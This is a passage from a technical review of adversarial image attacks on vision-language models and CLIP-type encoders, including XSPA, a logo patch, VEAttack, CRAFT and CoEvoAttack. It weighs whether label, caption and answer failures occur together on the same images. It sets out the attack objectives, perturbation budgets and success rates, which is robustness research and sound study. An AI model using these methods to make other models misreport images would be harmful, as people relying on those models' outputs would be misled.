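Hu and colleagues supported their claim about correlated failures with an experiment that measured damage one task at a time. They ran their attack, XSPA, on 300 COCO images. Its two crossing lines cover about 1.76 per cent of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and 1.04 per cent (1,532 pixels) in supplementary experiments at 384 × 384. The attack uses the weights of a CLIP-style surrogate, but not those of the six VLMs that later write the captions and answers.

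XSPA's objective lowers the score of the correct class relative to its rivals, pulls the image vector towards texts that describe something else, and pushes it away from texts that fit the original picture. Further terms discourage large spikes and abrupt jumps along the lines. Because the texts include wrong captions and wrong answers, the attack targets all three tasks from the start, although it never runs a captioner. XSPA therefore can't show that damage to labels spreads to captions by itself.

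For classification, Hu and colleagues used COCO's 80 category names as candidate labels and tested four encoders of the CLIP type.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after XSPA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 60.33% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% |

The attack success rates in the paper are 100 minus these accuracies, so they include images that the encoder misclassified before the attack. Such images account for up to 7 points for OpenAI's CLIP.

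GPT-4 scored each caption out of 100 for consistency with the image, and each answer out of 100 for correctness. The six VLMs include LLaVA-1.6 (the successor to LLaVA-1.5), the open-source model OpenFlamingo, and two versions of BLIP-2 with different encoders.

| Model | Caption score | Drop | Answer score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 → 46.40 | 32.20 | 68.00 → 47.45 | 20.55 |
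| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 → 44.20 | 27.90 | 64.00 → 48.87 | 15.13 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 → 11.60 | 58.60 | 45.00 → 14.29 | 30.71 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L encoder | 75.10 → 21.90 | 53.20 | 63.00 → 18.62 | 44.38 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G encoder | 74.96 → 59.00 | 15.96 | 54.00 → 19.72 | 34.28 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 → 40.90 | 35.60 | 68.00 → 43.67 | 24.33 |

Every score fell, most of them by a lot, but the losses on captioning and question answering were not proportional. Of the six models, BLIP-2 with the ViT-G encoder lost the least on captioning but the second most on question answering. OpenFlamingo lost almost twice as much on captioning as LLaVA-1.5, although both build on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The damage evidently depends a good deal on what the rest of the model does with the visual vectors.

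Hu and colleagues also ran three older attacks, which imitate natural light, shadows and changes of illumination. The illumination attack lowered every model's scores more on answers (by 20 to 26 points) than on captions (by 10.51 to 16.27 points). XSPA lowered caption scores more than answer scores in five of the six models. Since the same judge scored both attacks, the difference between the two scales can't explain this reversal. The reversal fits the geometry of margins, in which the direction of the displacement determines which task is damaged most.

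The shadow attack lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 93 to 79 per cent, but the damage hardly spread to LLaVA-1.6, which uses a CLIP-family encoder. LLaVA-1.6 lost 0.93 points on captions and none on answers.

### How small the change is, and how good the judges are

XSPA changes few pixels, but it can change each one a lot. In the supplementary experiments, each colour value on the lines may move by up to 0.25 of its full range, or about 64 steps out of 255. The sofa pixel with the values 180, 40 and 45 could have any red from 116 to 244, any green from 0 to 104 and any blue from 0 to 109. GPT-4o rated how natural the images look, using a four-point scale. The clean images averaged 3.65, the XSPA images between 2.71 and 2.89, and the images from older attacks between 1.78 and 2.32.

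Hu and colleagues call the attack imperceptible in their abstract, but in the supplementary material they accept only "sparse" and "low-coverage" as directly supported descriptions, and they refuse to infer from the attack's success that people can't see it. They also found that the crossed lines are not an especially strong choice. With the same number of pixels and the same limit per pixel, an attack that was free to pick the most influential pixels produced the chosen wrong label on 94.44 per cent of the images, against 83.44 per cent for XSPA.

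Another weakness of the caption scores is that they depend on which model assigns them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini score the same 60 LLaVA-1.5 outputs for each task, half of them from clean images. The two judges gave the same verdict on 93 per cent of answers, but their caption scores had a correlation of only 0.58. The intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in overall level as disagreement, was 0.30. GPT-4 scored the captions an average of 3.28 points higher on a 30-point scale, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

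A constant difference in how high the judges score would not affect the drops, since the same judge scores the captions before and after the attack, but disagreement about which captions are better would. Two GPT models may also miss the same errors, and human ratings were not yet available. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the caption differences as secondary evidence and don't base claims about transfer between tasks on them alone. The evidence from the answers is firmer, and these got worse by at least 15 points in every model.

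### A logo and a random patch

A visible disturbance can lower a caption score without exploiting any shared weakness, for instance by hiding part of the scene. Measuring how much of the damage comes from the optimisation requires an unoptimised disturbance for comparison. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control.

One attack places a logo on pairs of photographs, one in visible light and one in infrared. The logo keeps its outline, while a search procedure adjusts its colours, position and size until CLIP assigns a chosen wrong class to both photographs. The procedure uses only the scores CLIP returns. It succeeded on 29.09 per cent of the pairs from COCO and 90.00 per cent of the pairs from CrowdHuman, a dataset of people in crowds. A random patch never produced the chosen class in both photographs.

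Zhang and colleagues then gave the same altered images, without further optimisation, to the six VLMs that Hu and colleagues had tested. Unlike XSPA, this attack targets only the label, so any harm to captions or answers is a side effect. Averaged over the six models, the scores fell as follows.

| Output | Points lost with the logo | Points lost with a random patch |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, visible light | 11.3 | 6.7 |
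| Captions, infrared | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| Answers, visible light | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Answers, infrared | 4.7 | 1.0 |

On visible-light captions, the random patch alone accounts for more than half of the loss. In BLIP-2 with the ViT-L encoder, it accounts for nearly all of the loss, lowering the score by 4.56 points compared with 4.99 for the logo. Yet the random patch changed the label of both photographs in fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs. With the patch's effect subtracted, the optimised logo lowers scores by about 5 to 11 points on captions and 3 to 4 on answers, so the damage spread from labels to the other tasks, though by much less than the raw drops.

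Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the outputs named the chosen wrong class as an object in the scene. It appeared in 29.86 per cent of captions for visible-light images and 41.11 per cent of those for infrared images. For questions asking which object is present, it appeared in 23.36 and 47.26 per cent of answers, respectively. These rates are high for images not optimised for captions or answers, and they are the best evidence in this group of experiments that wrong content can carry over from one task to another.

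In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, however, the Ferrari logo, which is a drawing of a horse, goes with the target "horse", and the Evernote logo goes with "elephant". A model that finds a horse in such an image may be responding to the drawing, as any sound model might, and its labels, captions and answers would then agree even without an attack. The judging procedure is meant to separate objects in the scene from motifs on the logo, which guards against a caption such as "a person with a horse on his shirt", but it doesn't show why a model placed a horse in the scene. Testing the original logo in its usual colours would control for this, which a random patch doesn't.

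### Attacks on the encoder alone

The logo attack targets labels and XSPA targets all three tasks, but *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not target any task. It perturbs the image to turn the patch vectors of CLIP's encoder as far as possible from their original directions, which requires no labels, questions or language model. The target models use the same encoder, so the attack's success on them does not show that it transfers to an unknown model.

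Mei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo. The table gives averages over the three models for a budget of 4/255.

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Captions | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94% |
| Flickr30k | Captions | 71.6 | 5.1 | 93% |
| TextVQA | Questions about writing in the image | 33.3 | 8.1 | 76% |
| VQAv2 | General questions | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45% |
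| POPE | Whether a named object is present | 79.0 | 49.0 | 38% |

The caption scores are CIDEr values, which measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with human-written captions, with more weight on informative words. Scores can exceed 100, and they fall close to zero when a caption has little in common with the human ones, so these captions must have been almost useless. The attack could change every pixel, and its budget was 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the earlier example.

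The abstract of *VEAttack* reports a 75.7 per cent loss on question answering, but that figure is for TextVQA, and the loss on general questions was 45 per cent. Mei and colleagues explain the gap between captioning and question answering by attention, the weight that the language model gives to each part of its input. The model gave an average weight of 0.47 to the instruction and 0.08 to the image when answering questions, compared with 0.35 and 0.10 when captioning.

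The difference in the weight on the image is small, and guessing is a simpler explanation. A model can guess the answers to many yes-or-no questions, but it can rarely guess what is written on a sign. Guessing would also explain why the three question benchmarks differ so much from one another, which a general contrast between captions and answers does not explain.

Mei and colleagues also prove that a connector like LLaVA's passes the damage on. In the notation used earlier, with $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$,

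$$\lVert \Delta H_v \rVert_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta Z_v \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction. If this factor is above zero, any displacement of the patch vectors also changes the input to the language model. The inequality does not guarantee that the output becomes wrong, which depends on the margin. The proof also assumes that the connector is a single matrix, but LLaVA-1.5, the model in the experiments, has a two-layer connector.

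CLIP determines its labels from a pooled vector, which comes from a special class token in the encoder. Mei and colleagues attacked this token and the patch vectors separately and measured the effect on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, a comparison that bears directly on the link between labels and captions.

| Part of the encoder's output under attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 |
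| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Patch vectors only | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Both | 10.5 | 42.0 |

An attack on the class token alone eliminated most of the caption score, although LLaVA's language model never receives that token. The damage must therefore arise mostly in layers that the class token and the patch vectors share. Attacking the patch vectors directly did more harm, and adding the class token to that attack's objective weakened it.

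The effect depended heavily on whether the attacker had access to an encoder similar to the target's. When Mei and colleagues passed images optimised on OpenAI's CLIP to MiniGPT-4, whose encoder comes from the related EVA-CLIP, the COCO caption score fell from 96.7 to 53.3. In Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which uses a different encoder, the score fell only from 138.5 to 131.4.

### From retrieval to captions and locations

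Work on transfer between vision-language tasks began with image-text retrieval, in which a model matches images to their captions or captions to their images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, Liu, Zhou and He (2025) compared a new attack with two earlier ones, Co-Attack (2022) and SGA (2023). They optimised images to make retrieval fail in ALBEF, using a perturbation budget of 2/255, and then gave the images to BLIP, a separately trained captioner and the forerunner of BLIP-2.

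BLIP's CIDEr score on clean COCO images was 133.3. Co-Attack reduced it to 125.5, SGA to 116.0 and the new attack to 108.7, so the relative loss grew from 6 to 18 per cent over three years as methods improved. These attacks transferred across both task and model, but the losses were far smaller than the more than 90 per cent that Mei and colleagues caused using the target's own encoder. The new attack succeeded on 97 per cent of Flickr30k images against retrieval in ALBEF itself.

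A second test concerned visual grounding, the task of finding the region of an image that a phrase describes. The perturbation came from a version of ALBEF trained for retrieval and was applied to a version trained for grounding. Accuracy on the validation set fell from 58.5 to 54.3 per cent with Co-Attack, 53.6 with SGA and 49.0 with the new attack. These attacks also change a word of the text, so some of the loss may come from the altered phrase. This makes the test weaker evidence about the image representation than the captioning result.

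### Where the damage stays with one task

In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues tested whether images optimised to spoil a VLM's captions also spoil its answers to questions, and vice versa, with a budget of 4/255. They tried one attack that computes gradients through the entire model and another that uses surrogate models. Neither did much harm to the task it had not targeted, which complicates the theoretical prediction that captions and answers from the same VLM should be easy to harm together.

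A likely reason is that an attack through the whole model can exploit how the language model responds to one particular request. It needs to change only one output, and the easiest way to do that may leave other outputs alone. An attack on the encoder can't exploit that response, so it has to distort the vectors broadly.

The wording of the request creates the same difficulty. A perturbation that makes a model answer "blue" when someone asks for the sofa's colour may fail when someone rewords the question. Mei and colleagues cite CroPA, a 2024 attack that uses learnable prompts during optimisation so that the altered image misleads a VLM across many different texts. This requires computing gradients through the large language model, which takes a lot of computation and would be unnecessary if ordinary perturbations worked reliably from one prompt to the next.

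Attacking tasks that differ more can require conflicting changes to the perturbation. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared two tasks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The coarse task was retrieval with CLIP, and the fine-grained task was object detection with DenseCLIP, which other researchers had fine-tuned from CLIP. Retrieval accuracy is the percentage of images for which the right caption ranks first. The detection score, mean average precision, combines how well the model finds and names objects.

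| Target of the attack | Retrieval accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.24 | 24.0 |
| Retrieval | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| Detection | 42.08 | 0.0 |
| Both at the same time | 39.1 | 0.0 |
| Detection first, then CLIP | 0.24 | 5.1 |

Each attack destroyed performance on its own task but had little effect on the other. The abstract says that attacks from fine-grained tasks often transfer better than those from coarse ones. The table shows the opposite for detection. Retrieval lost 9 per cent of its accuracy under the attack on detection, while detection lost about 15 per cent of its score under the attack on retrieval.

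Even when the optimisation included both losses, the detection loss dominated and retrieval mostly survived. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of the two tasks often point in different directions. The experiments on indoor scenes showed a similar problem with segmentation. The staged attack in the last row avoids this conflict by using 6/255 of the budget on detection and the remaining 2/255 on CLIP. It ruins both tasks without a larger total change.

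So a perturbation that harms both tasks exists, but an attack on one task is unlikely to find it. An attacker who cares only about detection would leave retrieval mostly intact, though one who wants to damage both can do so with more effort. It is also unclear how much of the conflict comes from the tasks themselves. Fine-tuning changed DenseCLIP's encoder, so the two models no longer compute the same vectors, and a perturbation might be less effective for that reason alone. By contrast, captioning and question answering in LLaVA use identical vectors.

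### How many images fail at more than one task

These averages show that labels, captions and answers are all vulnerable to small or sparse changes in the image, but not whether the same images fail on each task. After the XSPA attack, for example, OpenAI's CLIP mislabelled 59.33 per cent of the 300 images, and LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers in 52.55 per cent of cases. If each image had one question, the label and the answer could both be wrong on anywhere from 12 to 53 per cent of the images. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 31 per cent.

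Even these limits include errors that the attack didn't cause, since 7 per cent of the labels and 32 per cent of the answers were already wrong before it. We can't calculate limits for captions, because an average consistency score doesn't show how many captions failed. In supplementary experiments, Hu and colleagues did count failures across tasks on the same altered images, for attacks aimed at producing wrong content chosen in advance.

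## Attacks whose damage is counted on the same image

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, ran four tasks on each altered image and counted how often all four went wrong. They tested the sequence-to-sequence models Florence-2, OFA and Unified-IO 2. In CrossVLAD, their benchmark for targeted attacks, the attacker picks an object in the photograph and a wrong object for the model to report instead. The attack succeeds fully only if the model reports the wrong object in every task.

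### The CrossVLAD benchmark

CrossVLAD contains 3,000 COCO photographs and 79 object swaps, such as cat to dog, bicycle to motorcycle and banana to apple. The original object fills 10 to 50 per cent of each photograph, is the only one of its kind there, and is mentioned in at least three of the five human captions. Zhao and colleagues also excluded photographs that contain the replacement category, so in a cat-to-dog swap, a model that reports a dog can't have found a real one.

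For the swap from cat to dog, the four tasks work as follows.

| Task | What the model receives | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | The image | The caption mentions a dog and no cat |
| Object detection | The image | A box with the label "dog" covers the cat |
| Region categorisation | The image and the cat's box | The label is "dog" |
| Object localisation | The image and the word "dog" | The returned box covers the cat |

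A box "covers" the cat if the area it has in common with the cat's true box is more than 0.6 of the area that the two boxes cover together. Let S be 1 if the attack succeeds on a task for image j, and 0 otherwise. The main measure is then

$$\text{CTSR-4} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{\text{cap}}^{\,j}\; S_{\text{det}}^{\,j}\; S_{\text{reg}}^{\,j}\; S_{\text{loc}}^{\,j}$$

The cross-task success rate CTSR-4 is the share of images on which the model reports the chosen wrong object in all four tasks, and CTSR-3 is the share on which it does so in at least three. On unaltered photographs, Florence-2 reported that object in at most 0.9 per cent of cases for any one task and never in all four, so the attack must cause almost every success.

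These measures ignore errors other than the chosen one. If the altered cat image gets the caption "an animal on a sofa", the caption no longer mentions a cat, but the attack counts as a failure because the caption doesn't mention a dog. The joint rate for errors of any kind must therefore be at least as high as CTSR-4, and may be much higher. Zhao and colleagues show examples of failed swaps between very different objects and observe that most of them still disrupt the original content, but they don't count these cases.

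### How CRAFT changes the object

Zhao and colleagues' own attack, CRAFT, doesn't use the output of any of the four tasks. It acts on the vectors that leave the image encoder. The attack first works out which cells of the patch grid the cat occupies and selects their vectors. The model's text encoder supplies a vector for "dog" and vectors for the other categories, including "cat". CRAFT then adjusts the pixels in 100 small steps, so that the cat's patch vectors move towards "dog" and away from everything else. The quantity it minimises is

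$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(F_R, E_{\text{neg}}) - \mathrm{sim}(F_R, E_{\text{pos}}) + 0.9\big)$$

where $F_R$ stands for the patch vectors of the object, $E_{\text{pos}}$ for the text vector of the replacement, $E_{\text{neg}}$ for those of the other categories, and sim for the cosine. The loss reaches zero only when "dog" leads by 0.9, which is an enormous lead on a scale from −1 to 1. CRAFT therefore keeps pushing long after a label has changed, which should make the wrong outputs more likely to agree with one another.

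With a budget of 16/255, CRAFT made Florence-2 report the replacement in 76.5 per cent of captions, 56.5 per cent of detections, 84.9 per cent of region labels and 64.9 per cent of localisations. The model did so in all four tasks on 47.1 per cent of the images, a figure called CTSR-4. When Zhao and colleagues used the features of the whole image instead of the object's patches, CTSR-4 fell to 15.0 per cent. Omitting the push away from other categories, which left only the pull towards the replacement, lowered it only slightly, to 46.0 per cent.

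The published CTSR-4, the share of images on which the attack succeeds on all four tasks, is 28.6 per cent for OFA and 48.5 per cent for Unified-IO 2, but neither model's results are internally consistent. On Unified-IO 2, the attack also reportedly succeeded on at least three tasks for 65.2 per cent of images. Together, these two figures require an average of at least 2.44 successes per image, but the four task rates add up to only 2.40. The OFA figures narrowly fail a similar check. Therefore, only CRAFT's Florence-2 results can be compared with the joint rate expected if successes on the four tasks were independent. That expected rate is 23.8 per cent, about half the observed rate.

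### Attacks on one task that spread to the others

CRAFT targets features that all four tasks use, so it is designed to affect them all. In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues attacked Florence-2 on the same images through the loss of one task, then ran the other three tasks on the altered images. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, is the product of the four rates.

| Task under attack | Caption | Detection | Region label | Localisation | All four | All four if independent |
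|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% | 13.2% |
| Region label | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% | 14.6% |
| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |

The attack on region labels produced the chosen object in all four tasks on 42.0 per cent of the images, almost as many as CRAFT. Although the attack never used a caption, more than half of the captions named the wrong object. Mei and colleagues found that attacks on LLaVA's captions did little harm to its answers, and that attacks on its answers did little harm to its captions. The results may differ because the four tasks in CrossVLAD all depend on the identity of the same object, whereas an answer about a colour or a number does not.

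The attack on localisation spread much less to other tasks. Florence-2 can return the cat's box when asked for a dog by selecting the cat as the best available match, without labelling it a dog in other tasks.

### Joint rates compared with independence

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran CRAFT on CrossVLAD with a budget of 32/255. Their CRAFT results pass the consistency checks for all three models. In the table below, the rate under independence is the product of the four task rates, and the ceiling is the lowest of them. Both columns were calculated for this report.

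| Model | Caption | Detection | Region label | Localisation | All four if independent | All four, observed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | 53.0% | 49.1% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 10.8% | 35.5% | 49.1% |
| OFA | 44.5% | 32.4% | 41.0% | 55.2% | 3.3% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 57.1% | 52.9% | 68.1% | 78.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 52.9% |

The observed joint rate is 3.3 times the independent rate for Florence-2, 6.3 times for OFA and 2.5 times for Unified-IO 2. The task rates were low enough that the joint rate could have been zero in all three models, so the strength of the attack did not force this result. When detection on Florence-2 reported the wrong object, the other three tasks also did so 72 per cent of the time. With 3,000 images, the standard error of each joint rate is below one percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the observed and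 independent rates.

Almost all of the excess lies in the images on which the attack succeeded on every task. CRAFT tends to change the object either for every task or for hardly any. If the tasks failed independently, exactly three would report the wrong object on 32.7 per cent of the Florence-2 images, but only 14.8 per cent of the images showed this result. On the half of the images where the attack succeeded on two tasks or fewer, it succeeded on an average of 0.9 tasks.

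This pattern shows only slightly in CTSR-3. The observed value is 50.3 per cent, not far above the 43.5 per cent expected if the errors were independent, because an excess of images with four wrong outputs and a shortage of images with three nearly cancel out.

Lin and colleagues also present their own attack, CoEvoAttack. It keeps nine candidate perturbations for each image, all confined to the object's box, and adjusts each one to bring the object's features closer to the replacement's text vector. After every step it keeps the best third and refills the group with random variations and mixtures of these. It also evolves a set of text vectors close to the original category and pushes the object away from them. At 32/255, its joint rates were 44.3 per cent for Florence-2, 22.4 for OFA and 51.0 for Unified-IO 2. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 23.0, 4.6 and 27.7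 per cent.

Lin and colleagues also varied the budget on Florence-2, which allows the same calculation for weaker and more informative attacks.

| Budget | Caption | Detection | Region label | Localisation | All four if independent | All four, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 63.6% | 0.0004% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 36.3% | 35.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 4.0% | 26.3% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% | 56.9% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 17.9% | 44.1% |
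| 32/255 | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 23.0% | 44.3% |
| 64/255 | 73.3% | 60.1% | 88.6% | 58.5% | 22.8% | 41.7% |

At 8/255, the joint rate was over six times what it would be if the errors were independent. At 4/255, it was 0.8 per cent, which is only 24 of 3,000 images, but independent errors would give about 0.01 of an image. The caption named the wrong object on about 42 images, and the attack succeeded completely on more than half of those.

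Localisation behaves differently from the other tasks. At 4/255, Florence-2 returned the original object's box for the replacement's name on 63.6 per cent of the images, while almost no captions or labels changed. So the localisation criterion can be met at a much smaller budget than it takes to make the model name the wrong object, which fits the poor spread of attacks on that task. Raising the budget beyond 8/255 made the attack less likely to succeed on localisation, which helps explain why the joint rate stopped rising.

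It is less certain that CoEvoAttack is stronger than CRAFT. CRAFT's CTSR-4 on Florence-2 was 47.1 per cent in the original experiments but 35.5 per cent in Lin and colleagues' rerun, even though the rerun had twice the budget. They give no reason for the drop. CoEvoAttack's 44.3 per cent is higher than the rerun figure but lower than the original. It is also unclear how they made the altered images for OFA and Unified-IO 2, because in one place they describe the tests on these models as tests of transfer from Florence-2. Neither problem invalidates the comparison with independence, which uses only rates from one set of images and one model. But if they made the images by attacking Florence-2, the OFA and Unified-IO 2 results would show errors spreading between models as well as between tasks.

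### Do some images simply give way more easily?

Differences in difficulty between images could also produce these joint rates. Suppose CRAFT could never succeed on about a third of the images, and on the rest Florence-2's wrong-object errors were independent across the four tasks. Given the task rates Lin and colleagues found for Florence-2, the joint rate would be 35.5 per cent, exactly as observed.

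This model is too simple, because it predicts a CTSR-3 of 61 per cent rather than 50. Adding a third group of images, on which the attack always succeeds at every task, removes the discrepancy. If this group makes up about 32 per cent of the images, and the attack succeeds or fails independently on each task for about another 47 per cent, the model reproduces all four task rates and both joint rates. Differences between images could therefore account for the entire excess in the table.

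There is other evidence that such differences are large. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) defines an image as attackable if a perturbation below a set size can fool the model, and as universally attackable if this holds for every model in a group. When images were ranked by the size of perturbation needed, the order was almost the same across attack methods, so an image that is easy to attack with one method is usually easy to attack with another.

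Success also depends on which objects are swapped. Zhao and colleagues tested swaps within and between groups of objects on Florence-2 and found that turning one animal into another generally worked more often than turning an animal into a kitchen object. A few distant swaps, such as from vehicles to sports equipment, succeeded unexpectedly often. The researchers suggest that objects that often appear together may be easier to exchange. A mixture of easy and hard swaps raises the joint rate in the same way as a mixture of easy and hard images.

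However, the shared encoder may itself cause such differences. CRAFT might move the patch vectors a long way in one cat image and hardly at all in another, and the model would then fail every task on the first image and none on the second.

CoEvoAttack already computes nine perturbations for each image but evaluates only the best one. Running the four tasks on the other eight would show whether captions and labels change together when the underlying image stays the same. However, the perturbations would not be a random sample, because the search selects and mixes its candidates.

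### Four tasks with nearly the same question

The tasks in CrossVLAD overlap a good deal. Detection and region categorisation both require the model to label the object, and differ mainly in whether it must also find the box. If a model detects a dog where the cat is, it will probably also label the cat's box "dog". Treating the tasks as independent therefore makes the product too small, which inflates the excess over it.

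Captioning and detection are a fairer pair to compare, because captioning produces a sentence about the whole scene and detection produces a set of labeled boxes. Neither paper reports how often both fail on the same image, but CTSR-4 gives a lower limit, since both fail on every image where the model reports the wrong object in all four tasks.

| Model, under CRAFT at 32/255 | Caption and detection if independent | Caption and detection, at least | φ, at least |
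|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | 26.0% | 35.5% | 0.38 |
| OFA | 14.4% | 20.4% | 0.26 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 30.2% | 40.5% | 0.42 |

The link therefore remains when only two rather different tasks are compared, but the ratio of the observed rate to the rate expected under independence drops to about 1.4. The correlation φ is at least moderate and could be considerably higher. The two-task comparison is a more cautious measure of the connection between captions and labels than the four-task ratios, but it also includes the effect of image difficulty.

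CrossVLAD contains no free-form question answering, so it cannot test whether answers fail along with classification and captions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that they did not test closed commercial models or questions about writing in images. The benchmark's selection rules also make agreement between the tasks more likely, because an object that fills a tenth of the picture and appears in most human captions is likely to appear in the model's caption too. Altering a small cup in the background could change its label without affecting the caption.

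Even without an attack, a single model can give conflicting outputs for the same image. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2023) compares captioning with question answering, localisation and image generation. In one of its examples, a model prefers a caption that mentions a computer keyboard, but is more likely to answer "laptop" when asked what the object in the lower right-hand corner is. So a change that moves an object's features towards "dog" might change the caption and still leave some answers about the object correct. We can't tell from the CrossVLAD results whether this happens, so it would have to be tested.

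### XSPA's test with labels, captions and answers

Hu and colleagues included question answering when they counted errors across tasks on the same image. They optimised each image on an OpenCLIP encoder, generated the caption with BLIP-2 and the answers with LLaVA-1.6, then checked whether all three outputs contained wrong content chosen beforehand.

Hu and colleagues counted only images that could show a new error. The caption of the clean image could not already mention the target category, and at least one of the planned wrong answers had to be absent before the attack. Of the 300 images, 224 had a usable question and 214 met both conditions. For comparison, they also ran the attack that can freely choose its pixels.

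| Output with the chosen wrong content | XSPA | Free choice of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 177 of 214 | 203 of 214 |
| Caption | 0 | 0 |
| At least one eligible answer | 9 | 8 |
| Every eligible answer | 3 | 3 |
| Label, caption and at least one answer | 0 | 0 |

XSPA changed 83 per cent of the labels as intended, but no captions and only 4 per cent of the answers if one wrong answer is enough to count as a success. When the attack could choose its pixels freely, 26 more images received the chosen label, but one fewer gave a chosen answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that the result "does not support a claim of correlated targeted failure" across the three tasks. This contradicts the simplest reading of their abstract, which refers to correlated semantic failures.

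If no caption contains the chosen content, the three tasks can't succeed together on any image, however they are related. The joint rate expected under independence, the highest possible joint rate and the observed joint rate are all zero, and φ is undefined because its formula would divide by zero. The test therefore shows that the chosen content did not transfer to captions, but not whether the tasks depend on one another. A count of 0 in 214 also doesn't prove that transfer is impossible, since a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent would be compatible with it at the usual 95 per cent level.

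Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the nine images with a chosen answer also had the chosen label. If the two outcomes were independent, the expected number would be 7.4. Even if all nine had the chosen label, the excess would be less than two images, which is too small to distinguish dependence from chance.

They also don't report untargeted joint failure. XSPA lowered average scores for both captions and answers in the main experiments, so the captions for these 214 images may well have got worse without mentioning the target.

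### Why the two designs give different results

The most important difference is that one model performs all four tasks in CrossVLAD, with the same encoder and decoder, whereas Hu and colleagues' test uses a different model for each task. Its labels come from OpenCLIP, its captions from a model with an EVA-CLIP encoder and its answers from one with an OpenAI CLIP encoder. None of these encoders uses a representation computed by another. The XSPA result is therefore mainly evidence about transfer between separately trained models, and does not directly contradict the claim that errors spread within one model.

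The attacks also change different vectors. XSPA changes CLIP's pooled vector, while the captioner and the answering model use patch vectors. CRAFT changes the patch vectors at the object's position, which the later layers of Florence-2 process for every task. The gain from 15.0 to 47.1 per cent when CRAFT concentrates on these patches suggests that the choice of patches matters a great deal. CRAFT also needs more access than XSPA, including the target model's weights and the object's box. Boxes from YOLOv10, an automatic detector, worked almost as well as the true ones, with a CTSR-4 of 45 per cent.

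The choice of test models probably made XSPA's result more negative. In the main experiments, LLaVA-1.6 lost the fewest points on answers, and the captioner appears to be the BLIP-2 version that lost the fewest on captions. A more vulnerable captioner, such as OpenFlamingo, might have repeated the target content more often, or might only have produced worse captions.

Finally, most of CrossVLAD's swaps are easy because its list pairs each object with another from the same group. Text about a dog is fairly close to text about a cat, and the two animals often appear in similar scenes.

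Content an attacker chooses can sometimes transfer to another model. Zhao and colleagues print a few images of cats, altered using Florence-2's weights, that OpenAI's GPT-4V identified as dogs. They give no success rate, so these examples can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' 0 in 214.

For a direct comparison, researchers could give XSPA's images to a captioner and an answering model that both use the encoder under attack, and count untargeted failures as well as chosen content. They could also ask the models in CrossVLAD free-form questions about the altered object, to test, for example, whether Florence-2 answers that an animal barks after its caption calls a cat a dog.

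## One perturbation across many images and models

XSPA, VEAttack and CRAFT all compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once, that causes errors when added to many different images, including images not used to optimise it. Kim and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used such a pattern to fool image classifiers.

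### When one pattern can work on many images

Let D measure how far apart two outputs of the encoder f are. A universal perturbation is the pattern δ within the budget that maximises the average over N images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

For a small δ, the displacement on image i is about $J_i\delta$, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian at that image. The average squared displacement is then

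$$\delta^{T}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{T}J_i\Big)\,\delta$$

Suppose that for one image the encoder triples changes along one pixel direction and preserves the size of changes along a perpendicular direction. For a second image, it preserves the first and triples the second. A perturbation of length 1 made for either image alone produces a squared displacement of 9 on that image. But any single perturbation of length 1 in these two directions, optimised or random, averages 5 over the pair. If the encoder amplified the same direction for both images, one perturbation would reach 9 on both.

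A universal perturbation that does much more harm than random noise is evidence that the encoder has similar sensitive directions for many images. The linear approximation is only rough at the perturbation sizes attackers use, and images still differ in their margins.

### VEV-UAP on labels and captions

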